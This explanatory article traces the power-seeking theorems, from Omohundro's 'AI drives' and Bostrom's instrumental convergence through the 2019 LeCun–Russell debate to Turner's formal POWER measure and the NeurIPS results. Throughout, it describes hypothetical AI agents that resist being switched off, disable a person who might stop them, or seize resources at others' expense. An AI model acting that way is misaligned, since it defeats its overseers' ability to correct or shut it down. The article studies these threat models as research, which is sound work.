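# The power-seeking theorems: from forum posts to a NeurIPS paper, and their author's later doubts

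## Background: the claim that almost any goal favours gaining power

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about idealised decision-makers. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that in many model environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which they treat as a form of seeking power. Alex Turner was then a doctoral student at Oregon State University. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted a much-revised version of the paper in 2021.

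The theorems formalize instrumental convergence, an older claim that agents with many different final goals would find the same intermediate aims useful, such as surviving and gaining resources. The claim matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because it implies that even a harmless-sounding goal could lead a capable system to act against human interests. Turner has since come to doubt that the theorems are relevant to real AI systems.

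### The informal argument

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The paper appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation from March 2008, made the case with the example of a chess-playing robot that takes whatever actions are most likely to achieve its goal. If someone unplugs the robot, it plays no more chess, so it rates any action that lets people unplug it as very bad. It will therefore resist being unplugged, although nobody gave it a fear of death. It will also seek space, time, energy and matter, because these help with almost every goal, and its chess goal includes no penalty for harming whoever held them before.

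Omohundro also gave a reason for treating advanced systems as maximisers. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy. He argued that a system able to rewrite itself would have an incentive to remove such flaws, and would end up close to the rational agent of economics, which acts to maximise the expected value of a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes). Most of the formal work that followed used this model of the agent.

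Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to the chess robot's reason for staying switched on. Omohundro reported that a nine-year-old nephew understood it easily, while audience members at earlier lectures had stood up, red in the face, to object.

The thesis got its name and standard wording from *The Superintelligent Will*, by the Oxford philosopher Bostrom (2012). He argued that attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He listed five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology, and resources.

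Suppose one agent's only goal is to make paperclips and another's is to calculate the digits of pi. These goals are unrelated, but either agent would stop making progress if someone switched it off, and would do worse by its current goal if someone changed that goal. Both would also benefit from more matter and energy, which the first could turn into wire and the second into computers.

Bostrom qualified this claim more than people tend to when they retell it. The reason for self-preservation applies to goals that extend some way into the future. An agent may not benefit from expanding if it lacks easy ways to gather resources or faces rivals of similar strength. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People in modern societies have no drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal.

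Bostrom argues that because certain things would help with many goals, many agents will in fact pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates these two claims, and the argument can fail at the step from the first to the second.

### A first formal model, with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), two researchers linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, described the case up to then as "purely philosophical". In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they set out to give it a mathematical model. Their model divides a universe into regions. At each time step, the agent chooses an action in every region and shares a pool of resources among the regions. The resources it allots to a region determine what it can do there, and actions may use up resources or yield new ones. A utility function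 scores the final state of each region, and the agent follows a feasible plan with the highest total score.

Suppose an agent is indifferent to a region where humans might live, so that every state of that region gets the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan within a region that may borrow resources, permanently loses none, and produces new ones. Their example is building solar panels, which take energy to make and later return it. If the region offers a cheap lunch whose yield would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could with no outside resources, then every optimal plan extracts resources from that region. A further theorem extends this conclusion to an agent that cares about the region a little, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most the agent could lose in the region.

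Their worked example is the Bit Universe, in which each region is a string of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently ruins the bit, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its utility is the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has zero weight, and the other regions together start with at least as many 0s as that region has bits, then every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has positive weight, the agent sets its bits to 1 or burns them, leaving at most one 0, regardless of what arrangement the inhabitants would have preferred.

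The argument depends heavily on how the model treats resources. A larger pool can only add to the available actions, so resources are "never detrimental", and the modeller decides beforehand what counts as one. Turner and Logan Riggs later objected to this in a forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*. They asked what "resources" are and why an AI's utility function must depend on them. The first objection is right, because we learn less from a proof that agents gather useful things if the model stipulates which things are useful. The second is a little unfair, since utility in the 2016 model depends on the state of the regions and resources matter only as means.

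Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged other limits. Their agent maximises perfectly, which comes close to assuming omniscience. It also stands outside its environment, so they can model its destruction only with an artificial rule, such as one that makes all its actions ineffective in certain states. They added that the theorems were not mathematically difficult and would look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro convincing.

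### The 2019 dispute

Many people found Omohundro unconvincing. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador disagreed with him in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an opinion piece published in Scientific American on 26 September 2019. They argued that intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not supply any. In their view, animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, but AI systems have no such history, so they do not need a survival instinct and have no reason to want to take over the world.

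LeCun shared the piece on Facebook, and a long public argument followed. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, answered that an AI could be dangerous without any instinct. He described an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a person who has a small chance of switching the agent off, and a button that switches off the person. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. Russell regarded this as a simple mathematical observation.

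LeCun replied that designers would have to be remarkably foolish to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards and no way to amend it, and that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee. LeCun also thought that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do. Russell pointed out that Facebook itself had once maximised clicks and then stopped, which looked like capable people choosing the wrong objective. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that people correct such mistakes.

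Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that killing people invites retaliation, so in nearly every realistic scenario some other course would serve the robot better. Yoshua Bengio, another leading machine-learning researcher, summarised the debate as a question of whether people can give machines the right values. He suspected that the two sides differed over how much remaining risk they would accept.

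They were partly arguing about different things. Russell had described one environment and one goal, Zador was estimating a share of all plausible scenarios, and LeCun was predicting what engineers would build. Nobody defined power or specified which goals and environments to count when asking how often seeking power is optimal. Turner and colleagues cite this dispute in their paper's introduction and present the theorems as a way to clarify it.

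### States, policies and rewards

Russell's coffee example is a Markov decision process (MDP), and the theorems are also about MDPs. An MDP models an environment as a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, the state is the game screen.

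*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* contains an MDP small enough to work through by hand. From a starting state, the agent can move to "candy" or "wait". From "wait", it can move to "chocolate" or "hug". Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, which the agent can never leave.

A reward function assigns a number to each state, and in the theorems it stands for the agent's goal. Suppose candy brings 0.6 at every time step, wait 0.1, chocolate 0.9 and hug 0.3. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "wait, then take the chocolate". To compare two policies, add up the rewards that each collects, with less weight on later ones. The discount rate, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less. If the rewards after the first move are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the total is

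r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

For a given reward function and discount rate, an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward. Going to the candy and staying there earns 0.6 at every step, for a total of 0.6/(1 − γ). Waiting and then taking the chocolate earns 0.1 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount rate | Candy at once | Wait, then chocolate | Optimal first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | candy |
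| 0.9 | 6.0 | 8.2 | wait |

The switch comes at a discount rate of 0.625. Above that, the future counts for enough that a poor first step is worth taking.

If we swap the rewards for chocolate and hug, the agent ends up somewhere else, but at a discount rate of 0.9 its best first move is still to wait. This is a small example of the paperclip-and-pi argument. An agent that values candy above everything else, however, does best by taking it immediately. Any general claim therefore needs some way of counting reward functions, and the 2021 theorems rest on a particular one.

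Turner and colleagues define the environment without a reward function so that they can hold the world fixed and vary the goal. Their results concern optimal policies. A policy produced by training may not be optimal for the reward it was trained on, and they left extending their results to trained policies for future work.

### From side effects to power

Turner came to the subject while working on how to stop an AI system from causing damage that nobody thought to forbid. *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a series of illustrated posts that Turner wrote as TurnTrout on the discussion forum LessWrong, addresses three questions: why some events seem like a big deal to us, whether most agents best achieve their goals by seeking power, and how to keep an agent from having catastrophic incentives.

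In a September 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described two hopes for this line of work. The practical one was that a robot working among breakable things would do its job without breaking them. The much larger one was that a very capable system might do something useful while changing the world only a little, even though nobody can write down an objective that captures everything people care about. By then Turner had become less optimistic about the larger hope, partly because competing firms would be under pressure to raise the permitted amount of impact.

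Turner's method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a partial goal, such as crossing a room, and penalises each action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In the first experiments, these other goals were randomly generated reward functions. In one test environment, the agent could take a short route to its target by shoving a box irreversibly into a corner. Shoving the box changes what the agent can achieve later, so the penalty favours a slightly longer route.

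Random goals contain no information about boxes, vases or human wishes, so it is not obvious why keeping them within reach should also protect something people care about. When the interviewer Daniel Filan asked Turner about this, Turner said that in 2019 there had been only an intuitive answer, which was that abilities tend to go together. For example, a dead agent can do nothing, and a faster one can do most things better. Turner wrote the power paper to find out what in the structure of the world makes abilities go together. An agent's ability to achieve many different goals is also close to what people ordinarily mean by power, and the paper later turned that idea into a formal measure. In *Reframing Impact*, the post on power opens the second of three parts, before the posts on penalties.

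### How the forum and the conference review work

Nobody referees a LessWrong post before it appears. Readers vote on it and comment in public, often within hours, and can return to it years later. The author can reply and edit the post at any time. Moderators add some posts to a curated list, and in an annual review users nominate and reassess posts from an earlier year.

NeurIPS sends each submission, without its authors' names, to several reviewers, who score it and write assessments. The authors then have a limited time to reply. The reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior reviewer, the area chair, recommends that the organisers accept or reject it. NeurIPS also names a small share of accepted papers "spotlights".

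### Timeline

- February 2008: Omohundro publishes *The Basic AI Drives*.
- May 2012: Bostrom publishes *The Superintelligent Will*.
- 2016: Benson-Tilsen and Soares publish *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.
- 2019: Turner begins *Reframing Impact* (July); LeCun, Russell and others debate instrumental convergence (September); Turner and Riggs post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (December).
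- 2021: NeurIPS accepts *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* as a spotlight.
- 2022: NeurIPS accepts the follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.
- 16 May 2023: Turner adds a note to the 2019 post, calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment".
- June 2026: Thorstad publishes *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

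## Power as the average ability to achieve goals, and why power and optimal action come apart

In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner starts from the everyday sense of power and cites the philosopher Faridun Sattarov's view that power is an ability or potential. Money gives people power because it helps with many aims. What counts as a resource depends on the situation. For example, banknotes would be little use to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. Such a definition needs no list of useful things, whereas Benson-Tilsen and Soares had to add resources to their model by hand.

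### The definition of POWER

Turner and colleagues write POWER in capitals to distinguish their formal measure from the ordinary word. The POWER of a state is how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many reward functions, with the best policy for each. Definition 5.2 of their paper amounts to this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, γ is the discount rate, and R is a reward function drawn from a distribution that the modeller chooses. The other parts work as follows:

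- V_R(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest total discounted reward that any policy can collect from s under R. It includes the reward for s itself.
- Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent receives whatever it does next.
- The next reward has weight γ in the total. Dividing by γ gives it full weight, which leaves r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the part the agent can still influence.
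- A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), so multiplying by 1 − γ turns the total into an average per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

The formula is undefined when the discount rate is exactly 0 or 1, so in those cases the paper uses the limit of POWER as the discount rate approaches that value.

In the simplest version of the candy example, an agent can go to candy, chocolate or a hug and then stays there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For any reward function, the best policy goes to the state with the highest reward and collects it at every step. The POWER of the starting state is therefore the expected value of the highest of the three draws.

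With n draws, the probability that all of them fall below x is xⁿ. The expected highest draw is the integral of 1 − xⁿ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1). One option gives a POWER of 1/2, two give 2/3, and three give 3/4. Each additional option adds less than the one before. The second adds 1/6, and the eleventh adds 1/132.

With the "wait" state restored, the agent can reach chocolate or the hug, but only by going through "wait". If the discount rate γ is close to 0, only the next state matters, so the agent picks the better of candy and wait, and POWER is about 2/3. If γ is close to 1, almost all the reward comes from the state where the agent ends up. It can choose among three such states, so POWER is about 3/4. In between, POWER is 2/3 + γ²/12. It rises with γ even though the environment stays the same, because an agent that cares more about the future benefits more from the later choice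 between chocolate and the hug.

### What it means to seek POWER

One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to a state with more POWER. At the start of the waiting game, waiting leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and taking the candy leads to one with a POWER of 1/2, so waiting seeks more POWER.

This definition compares actions at one state and one discount rate, and does not classify agents as power-seeking or not. Turner's example is a clown who steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. Whether the clown gained power overall has no clear answer, but he sought POWER when he stole the money and gave it up when he burned it. The discount rate can also reverse the comparison. Suppose two roommates agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first gains POWER at low discount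 rates, and the second gains it at high ones.

Optimal agents usually use up the POWER they gain. An agent that waits and then takes the chocolate drops from a POWER of 2/3 to 1/2, much as people earn money and then spend it. Turner concluded that no theorem could show that optimal agents always gain or keep POWER. A theorem could only show what they tend to do when they choose between more and less of it.

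The paper also shows that an agent's POWER changes little when it takes a step it can immediately reverse. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at a discount rate of 0.99. An agent that cares about the distant future can therefore lose a lot of POWER in one step only if it cannot step straight back.

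### Empowerment, lottery tickets and unknown environments

Researchers already had a measure of an agent's control, called empowerment. Christoph Salge and colleagues defined it in 2014 as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent could bring about, so eight possible observations give three bits. Empowerment can be calculated without a distribution over goals, which is an advantage over POWER.

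Turner and colleagues objected that measuring empowerment requires choosing a number of steps, n, and that the result can depend heavily on this choice. For example, an agent might start in a room with two doors, each leading to a side room whose only exit leads back. If n is odd, the agent could end up in either side room, so its empowerment is one bit; if n is even, it must end up back in the middle, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore doesn't converge as n grows, whereas POWER approaches 7/12 for uniform rewards as the discount rate approaches 1.

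They also objected that empowerment misses how choices at different times combine. Suppose one café serves candy with tea and chocolate with coffee, while a second lets customers choose the sweet and then the drink. The sweet lasts one step and the drink lasts forever. At each step, a customer in either café could be having one of two things, so empowerment is the same in both. But a customer who wants candy and coffee can get both only in the second. With uniform rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, POWER is about 0.62 in the first café and 0.67 in the second.

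These objections apply to the simplest form of empowerment. Turner and colleagues accept that another version could avoid them, perhaps by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states. They prefer POWER because it is based on optimal value, which is already the central quantity in an MDP.

Another problem is that POWER is defined using optimal value, which assumes that an agent can find the best policy for any goal, however unlikely a real agent would be to discover it. For example, some policy leads you to buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery.

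The paper illustrates this with an environment in which the agent has an astronomically large number of actions, which we can picture as buttons in two rooms. In the left room, half the buttons lead to one final outcome and half to another. In the right room, one button leads to a third outcome, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, the right room has more POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3 for the left). But an agent that learns by pressing buttons at random will almost certainly never find the two special buttons in the right room. The left room is better for that agent because it can reach two outcomes there and, in practice, only one in the right room.

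Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each goal with the best policy the agent knows. Before the agent has learned anything, it presses buttons at random, and its POWER is 1/2. Once it knows about every button except the two special ones, it can choose among three outcomes, and its POWER is 3/4. If it knows everything, it can choose among five, and its POWER is 5/6. An agent can thus gain power by learning as well as by moving somewhere better. This version is closer to what people mean by power, but the paper's main theorems use the original definition, which measures what an agent could achieve if it understood its environment perfectly.

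Nobody can calculate either version for a realistic environment. Turner called this infeasible in a comment on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, and suggested combining the theorems with intuition and evidence from toy models.

### Optimality probability

Instrumental convergence is a claim about what agents do, which we cannot infer from POWER alone. The paper therefore also defines the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that the action is optimal when we draw the reward function from a given distribution. Turner noticed that Zador's claim about nearly all scenarios, made in the 2019 dispute, has the same form.

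In the waiting game, an agent with a discount rate close to 0 compares only the rewards of candy and wait, so each is optimal for about half of all reward functions. If the discount rate is close to 1, the optimal choice is the one that leads to the final state with the highest reward. Candy, chocolate and the hug are equally likely to be that state, and the agent can reach chocolate or the hug only by waiting, so waiting is optimal for about 2/3 of reward functions. For discount rates in between, the share is 1/2 + γ/6.

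Here the action that seeks more POWER is also optimal for more goals. The same is true of tic-tac-toe if we score the final boards at random instead of by who won. Turner describes a position in which five moves end the game at once and a sixth allows play to continue to any of five other final boards. With a discount rate close to 1, each of the ten boards has the same chance of being the best, so playing on is optimal for 50% of reward functions and each of the other moves for 10%. The POWER after playing on is 5/6, compared with 1/2 after a move that ends the game. Playing on is therefore higher on both measures, but it is optimal for five times as many reward functions as any other move and leads to only 5/3 times as much POWER.

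### The claim of December 2019 and its correction

The original forum post claimed, without qualification, that optimal policies tend to seek power. Turner later explained in a comment on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that this claim rested partly on a misinterpreted result. The researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out the mistake, and Turner quickly amended the post and published an explanation.

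The explanation distinguished the POWER of the state an agent moves to from the contribution each possible future makes to the POWER of the agent's current state. A future's contribution is the probability that it is the best one, multiplied by the average reward it brings when it is the best. For uniform rewards and a discount rate near 1, that average lies between 1/2 and 1, so the probabilities and contributions are roughly proportional. For example, if one future contributes four times as much as another, it is at least twice as likely to be the best. This does not imply that agents tend to move to the state with the most POWER.

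Appendix B of the 2021 paper gives an example in which the optimal action usually leads to the state with less POWER. The agent can go north, to a state with a POWER of 3/4, or northeast, to a state with a POWER of 2/3. When rewards are uniformly distributed and the discount rate approaches 1, north is optimal for 1/3 of reward functions and northeast for the other 2/3.

An everyday example with the same numbers shows how this can happen. A traveller can go to an inn or straight to a railway station. At the inn, the traveller can stay forever or walk on to the station. From the station, the traveller must take a train to one of two cities and stay there forever. The inn's POWER is 3/4 because the traveller can still end up in any of three places, while the station's is 2/3 because only the two cities remain.

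The inn is the best of the three places for a third of all reward functions. For the other two-thirds, one of the cities is best and stopping at the inn only delays the journey, so it is optimal to go straight to the station, even though this leaves fewer choices. Comparing contributions to the starting point's POWER correctly identifies the station as the more common choice. Each of the three final places contributes 1/4, so the two cities together contribute twice as much as the inn.

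The two measures rank the two choices differently because POWER depends on how much better one action is for each goal, while optimality probability depends only on which action is better. Travellers who most want to stay at the inn would lose an average of 1/4 per step if they had to go to the station. Those who most want a city lose almost nothing by stopping at the inn first, because the delay is only one step in a very long future. A third of travellers most want the inn, so its average lead is a third of 1/4, or 1/12, which is the difference between 3/4 and 2/3.

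A commenter on the post compared this to a tournament. If policies are players, POWER is like a player's average performance and optimality probability is like the number of first places. A player who often comes second can have an excellent average and few wins. Turner agreed this was roughly right, and added that neither more power nor a higher optimality probability implies the other.

### A counterexample from skewed rewards

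Turner rewrote the post about a year later and added a counterexample with a different cause. The agent can go up, to a state with no further choices, or right, to a state with one. Any sensible notion of power should favour going right. But Turner reports that, at a certain discount rate, going up has about a 91% chance of being optimal if rewards follow a quadratic distribution, in which the probability of a reward below x is x².

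Turner's explanation is that this distribution is skewed, with most rewards fairly high and a few very low. An agent that goes up receives the same reward repeatedly, so its result depends on a single draw. An agent that goes right passes through several states and receives a weighted average of several draws, which is less likely to be extremely high.

This reasoning is sound, but the quadratic distribution cannot produce 91%. If Y is the average reward from going right, the single reward from going up exceeds Y with probability 1 − Y². One draw has a mean of 2/3, and having a choice cannot lower the average, so the mean of Y is at least 2/3 and the mean of Y² is at least 4/9. Going up is therefore optimal for at most 5/9 of reward functions, or about 56%.

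A more lopsided distribution does give a figure close to Turner's. Suppose each state has a 90% chance of a reward of almost exactly 1 and a 10% chance of almost exactly 0. Going right leads through a corridor of fifty states to a choice between two final ones, and the discount rate is 0.98. If the state above has a high reward, as it does for 90% of reward functions, going up is almost always better, because the chance that all fifty corridor states have high rewards is only about 0.5%. But the state above has a POWER of only 0.9, compared with about 0.93 for the first state of the corridor, because the choice at the end raises the average. Going up earns slightly more than going right for about 90% of reward functions, but almost nothing for the other 10%.

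If the discount rate is close enough to 1, the corridor stops mattering, and heading for the two final states rather than the single one is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions. The rewritten post replaces the general claim with conditions under which the POWER-seeking action is also optimal for more goals. One of them applies when the discount rate is close to 1 and two actions lead to separate sets of final outcomes, one strictly larger than the other in the relevant sense. The waiting game meets this condition, but the choice between the inn and the station does not, because a traveller can reach the same two cities from both.

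The title changed as well. An earlier one was *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*, and the word "often" came later.

### The paper from version 1 to version 6

The paper changed along with the post. Turner and colleagues put successive versions on the preprint server arXiv, where readers can still compare them. Turner says the first year's work took several hundred hours. The early results applied only to agents that give the distant future full weight, in environments without randomness.

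| | Early version | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Title | *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* | *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* |
| Discount rate | the limit at 1 | one theorem for all rates between 0 and 1, others for rates near 1 |
| Environment | finite, without chance | finite, with or without chance |
| Rewards | independent and identically distributed | independent and identically distributed |

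In the discussion in version 6, Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected optimal policies to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They presented this as an extrapolation from their results.

Two critics of the work, Shah and Andrew Critch, are co-authors of the paper that NeurIPS accepted. Shah had helped find the mistake in the post. Critch had asked what was converging in "instrumental convergence", since the definition describes no process that ends in an optimal policy. Turner switched to "robustly instrumental", the term used in version 6. It did not catch on, and Turner later went back to "convergently instrumental" in the post.

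All six versions assume that rewards are independent and identically distributed, meaning that every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution and doesn't depend on any other state's reward. This assumption lets us calculate exact shares of reward functions by counting states. Version 6 applies it to a small grid world from Russell's AI textbook, with eleven states where an agent could stay forever. If one of these stands for shutdown, it has a 1/11 chance of being the best, so an agent with a discount rate close to 1 should avoid it for 10/11 of reward functions.

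Real goals are not like this. Someone who rewards a robot for a clean kitchen will probably also reward it for a kitchen that is clean except for one cup. Turner and colleagues knew the assumption was unrealistic, but wrote in version 6 that they could prove little of interest without it. If any distribution is allowed, it could reward only candy, and then every agent should take the candy.

They suspected that seeking power would also be optimal for more realistic goals, such as cleaning a room, creating a vaccine or making coffee, since a deactivated agent can do none of these. But this repeats the informal argument about the coffee robot, using three hand-picked goals. By July 2021 they had theorems that didn't need the assumption, based on counting the different ways to shuffle the same rewards among the states.

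## "Most" reward functions: the theorems NeurIPS accepted

Turner spent about half a year, on and off, looking for a way to drop the assumption that rewards are independent and identically distributed. The version NeurIPS accepted does so by comparing each reward function with others that assign the same reward values to different outcomes. For example, it compares the function that rewards only candy with one that rewards only chocolate and one that rewards only the hug, and an agent with either of the latter two should wait.

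### Shuffling the rewards

A permutation φ (phi) of the states shuffles them. Applying φ to a reward function R produces a new reward function, φ·R, which gives the state φ(s) the reward that R gave to s. This rearranges the same rewards among the states. The orbit of R is the set of all reward functions that permutations can produce from R.

If an environment has n states and their rewards all differ, the orbit has n! members, which is 6 for three states and 3,628,800 for ten. The orbit is smaller when some states share a reward. For example, the orbit of a function that rewards only one state has n members, one for each state.

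Suppose an agent can either shut down or continue, and continuing lets it choose between A and B. Shutdown, A and B are terminal states. The agent maximises its average reward per time step over an endless future, so only the reward of the state where it ends up matters. The three end states have the rewards 5, 1 and 0 in some order:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | shut down |
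| 5 | 0 | 1 | shut down |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | continue to A |
| 0 | 5 | 1 | continue to A |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | continue to B |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | continue to B |

Continuing is best in four of the six versions, because the 5 is in each place equally often and continuing leads to two of the three places. The same is true for any three different rewards, such as 500, 1 and 0. A full orbit also shuffles the rewards of the states the agent passes through on the way. If all the rewards differ, this multiplies the number of versions, but continuing is still best in two-thirds of them.

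### What counts as "most"

The paper's definition 6.5 compares two quantities, f₁ and f₂. They might be the POWER of two states (how well an agent could do from each, on average) or the probabilities that two actions are optimal. The first is at least as great as the second "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit,

number of versions with f₁ > f₂ ≥ number of versions with f₁ < f₂.

In the example above, f₁ is 1 if continuing is optimal and 0 if it is not, and f₂ is defined the same way for shutting down. Continuing is optimal in four cases and shutting down in two.

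Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote among the members of an orbit, in which tied versions abstain. If the rewards are 5, 5 and 0, there are three versions. In two of them, shutdown and one of the other states both have a 5, so shutting down and continuing are equally good. In the third, shutdown has the 0, so continuing is better. Continuing therefore wins by one vote to zero, with two abstentions.

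This is weaker than the everyday "most" in one respect, since half of the votes are enough. If the agent could choose only between shutdown and A, each choice would be best in half of the versions, so each would count as at least as good as the other "for most" reward functions. The main results therefore have a second part, which gives a condition under which the reverse relation fails, meaning that at least one orbit contains an outright majority for the larger set of options. An outright majority in every orbit is impossible, because if all the rewards are equal, the orbit has a single member, for which the options tie.

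In another respect the notion is very demanding, because the relation has to hold in every orbit, and each reward function belongs to exactly one orbit. Even for an unusual set of numbers, such as one huge reward and many tiny ones, at least half of the untied ways of assigning them will favour the larger set.

Even if most versions give state B more POWER than A, and most give C more POWER than B, it doesn't follow that most versions rank all three in that order, because two groups that each contain just over half of an orbit may have very few members in common. Turner and colleagues point this out in a footnote about their own example.

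The definition also covers distributions over reward functions, which can represent uncertainty about an agent's goal. Suppose a designer knows that exactly one of the three end states has a reward, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it is shutdown and a 5% chance each for A and B. Shuffling these probabilities among the states gives three versions of the belief, with the 90% on shutdown, A or B. Continuing is more likely to be optimal in two of them, but under the designer's actual belief, shutting down is optimal with 90% probability. The theorem correctly describes the orbit but doesn't show which version is true.

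The theorem about orbits could replace the earlier theorems because it includes them as a special case. If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, shuffling the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. "At least half" of the orbit must then include that member, so the relation holds for the distribution itself.

### Why swapping the rewards works

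The proofs use a standard way of separating what an agent does from what it is rewarded for. A policy's visit distribution lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later visits discounted:

f(s′) = sum over t of γᵗ × (probability of being in s′ at time t)

The total discounted reward is then the sum, over all states, of f(s′) × R(s′). Each visit distribution f is one option the environment offers. If we swap the same two states in both the visit distribution and the reward function, the total stays the same.

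One set of options contains a copy of another if some permutation turns every option in the second set into an option in the first. Applying the permutation twice must change nothing, so it can only swap pairs of states and leave the others alone. In the example, swapping shutdown and A turns "stay in shutdown forever" into "stay in A forever", and A is one of the two states where the agent can end up if it continues.

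The core of the proof has four steps. Let S be the smaller set, L the larger set, and C the copy of S inside L.

1. Take any reward function for which the best option in S is strictly better than everything in L. It is then also better than everything in C, since C is part of L.
2. Swap the rewards of the states that the permutation exchanges. S and C trade values, so the best option in C is now worth what the best option in S was worth before, and the reverse.
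3. C is now strictly better than S. L contains C, so L is strictly better than S too.
4. Repeating the swap restores the original reward function. Two different functions therefore can't turn into the same one, and every vote for S has its own matching vote for L.

In the table, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and A turns the two versions that favour shutdown, (5, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 1), into (1, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 1), so at least as many versions favour A as favour shutdown. Exchanging the rewards of shutdown and B instead produces the two remaining versions, which favour B, so four of the six versions favour A or B over shutdown.

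The agent may also have options outside both sets. An option in L might then beat everything in S and still not be optimal, because one of those other options is better. If that other option passes through any of the exchanged states, the swap changes its value too, and the argument can fail. Some of the results therefore require the remaining options to be separate from the two sets.

### The five results

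The table below gives the main results of the 2021 paper. An option is "useful" here if some reward function makes it strictly better than all the others. A long-run option is the share of time an agent spends in each state over an endless future. The share is 100% for a state the agent stays in forever, and 50% for each of two states it keeps alternating between.

| Result | Condition | Conclusion for most reward functions or distributions | Discount rate |
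|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 6.6 | The options from state X contain a copy of the useful options from state Y | X has at least as much POWER as Y | every rate from 0 to 1 |
| Proposition 6.9 | The options after action a contain a copy of those after action b, and the agent has no other route that upsets the comparison | Action a leads to at least as much POWER as b and is at least as likely to be optimal | every rate from 0 to 1 |
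| Proposition 6.12 | The long-run options from X contain a copy of the useful long-run options from Y | X has at least as much POWER as Y | the limit at 1 |
| Theorem 6.13 | One set of long-run options contains a copy of another, and the other useful ones share no states with either | The best long-run option is at least as likely to be in the larger set | average reward only |
| Corollary 6.14 | The agent can be sure of reaching either of at least two states where it can stay forever | For any such state, ending up elsewhere is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up there | average reward only |

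The results about POWER assume that rewards are bounded, while those about optimality apply to any distribution. The second part of each result, which rules out the reverse relation, needs something extra in the larger set. For corollary 6.14, a third state where the agent can stay forever is enough.

Proposition 6.9 has a separate condition for each half of its conclusion. For the claim about POWER, the agent must be unable to return to its starting point after taking action b. For the claim about optimality, it must have no way to reach the states beyond a and b except by taking one of those actions at the starting point. In the paper's example, the agent can go left or right into two similar branches, but the right branch has two states where it can stay forever and the left has only one. Swapping the branches turns every reward function that favours left into one that favours right, at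 any discount rate.

Such a match is hard to find because the copy has to reproduce every option step by step, including its timing. The example with shutdown, A and B fails this test if reaching A or B takes an extra step through a junction, because staying in shutdown from the first move onwards then has no exact counterpart on the side with A and B.

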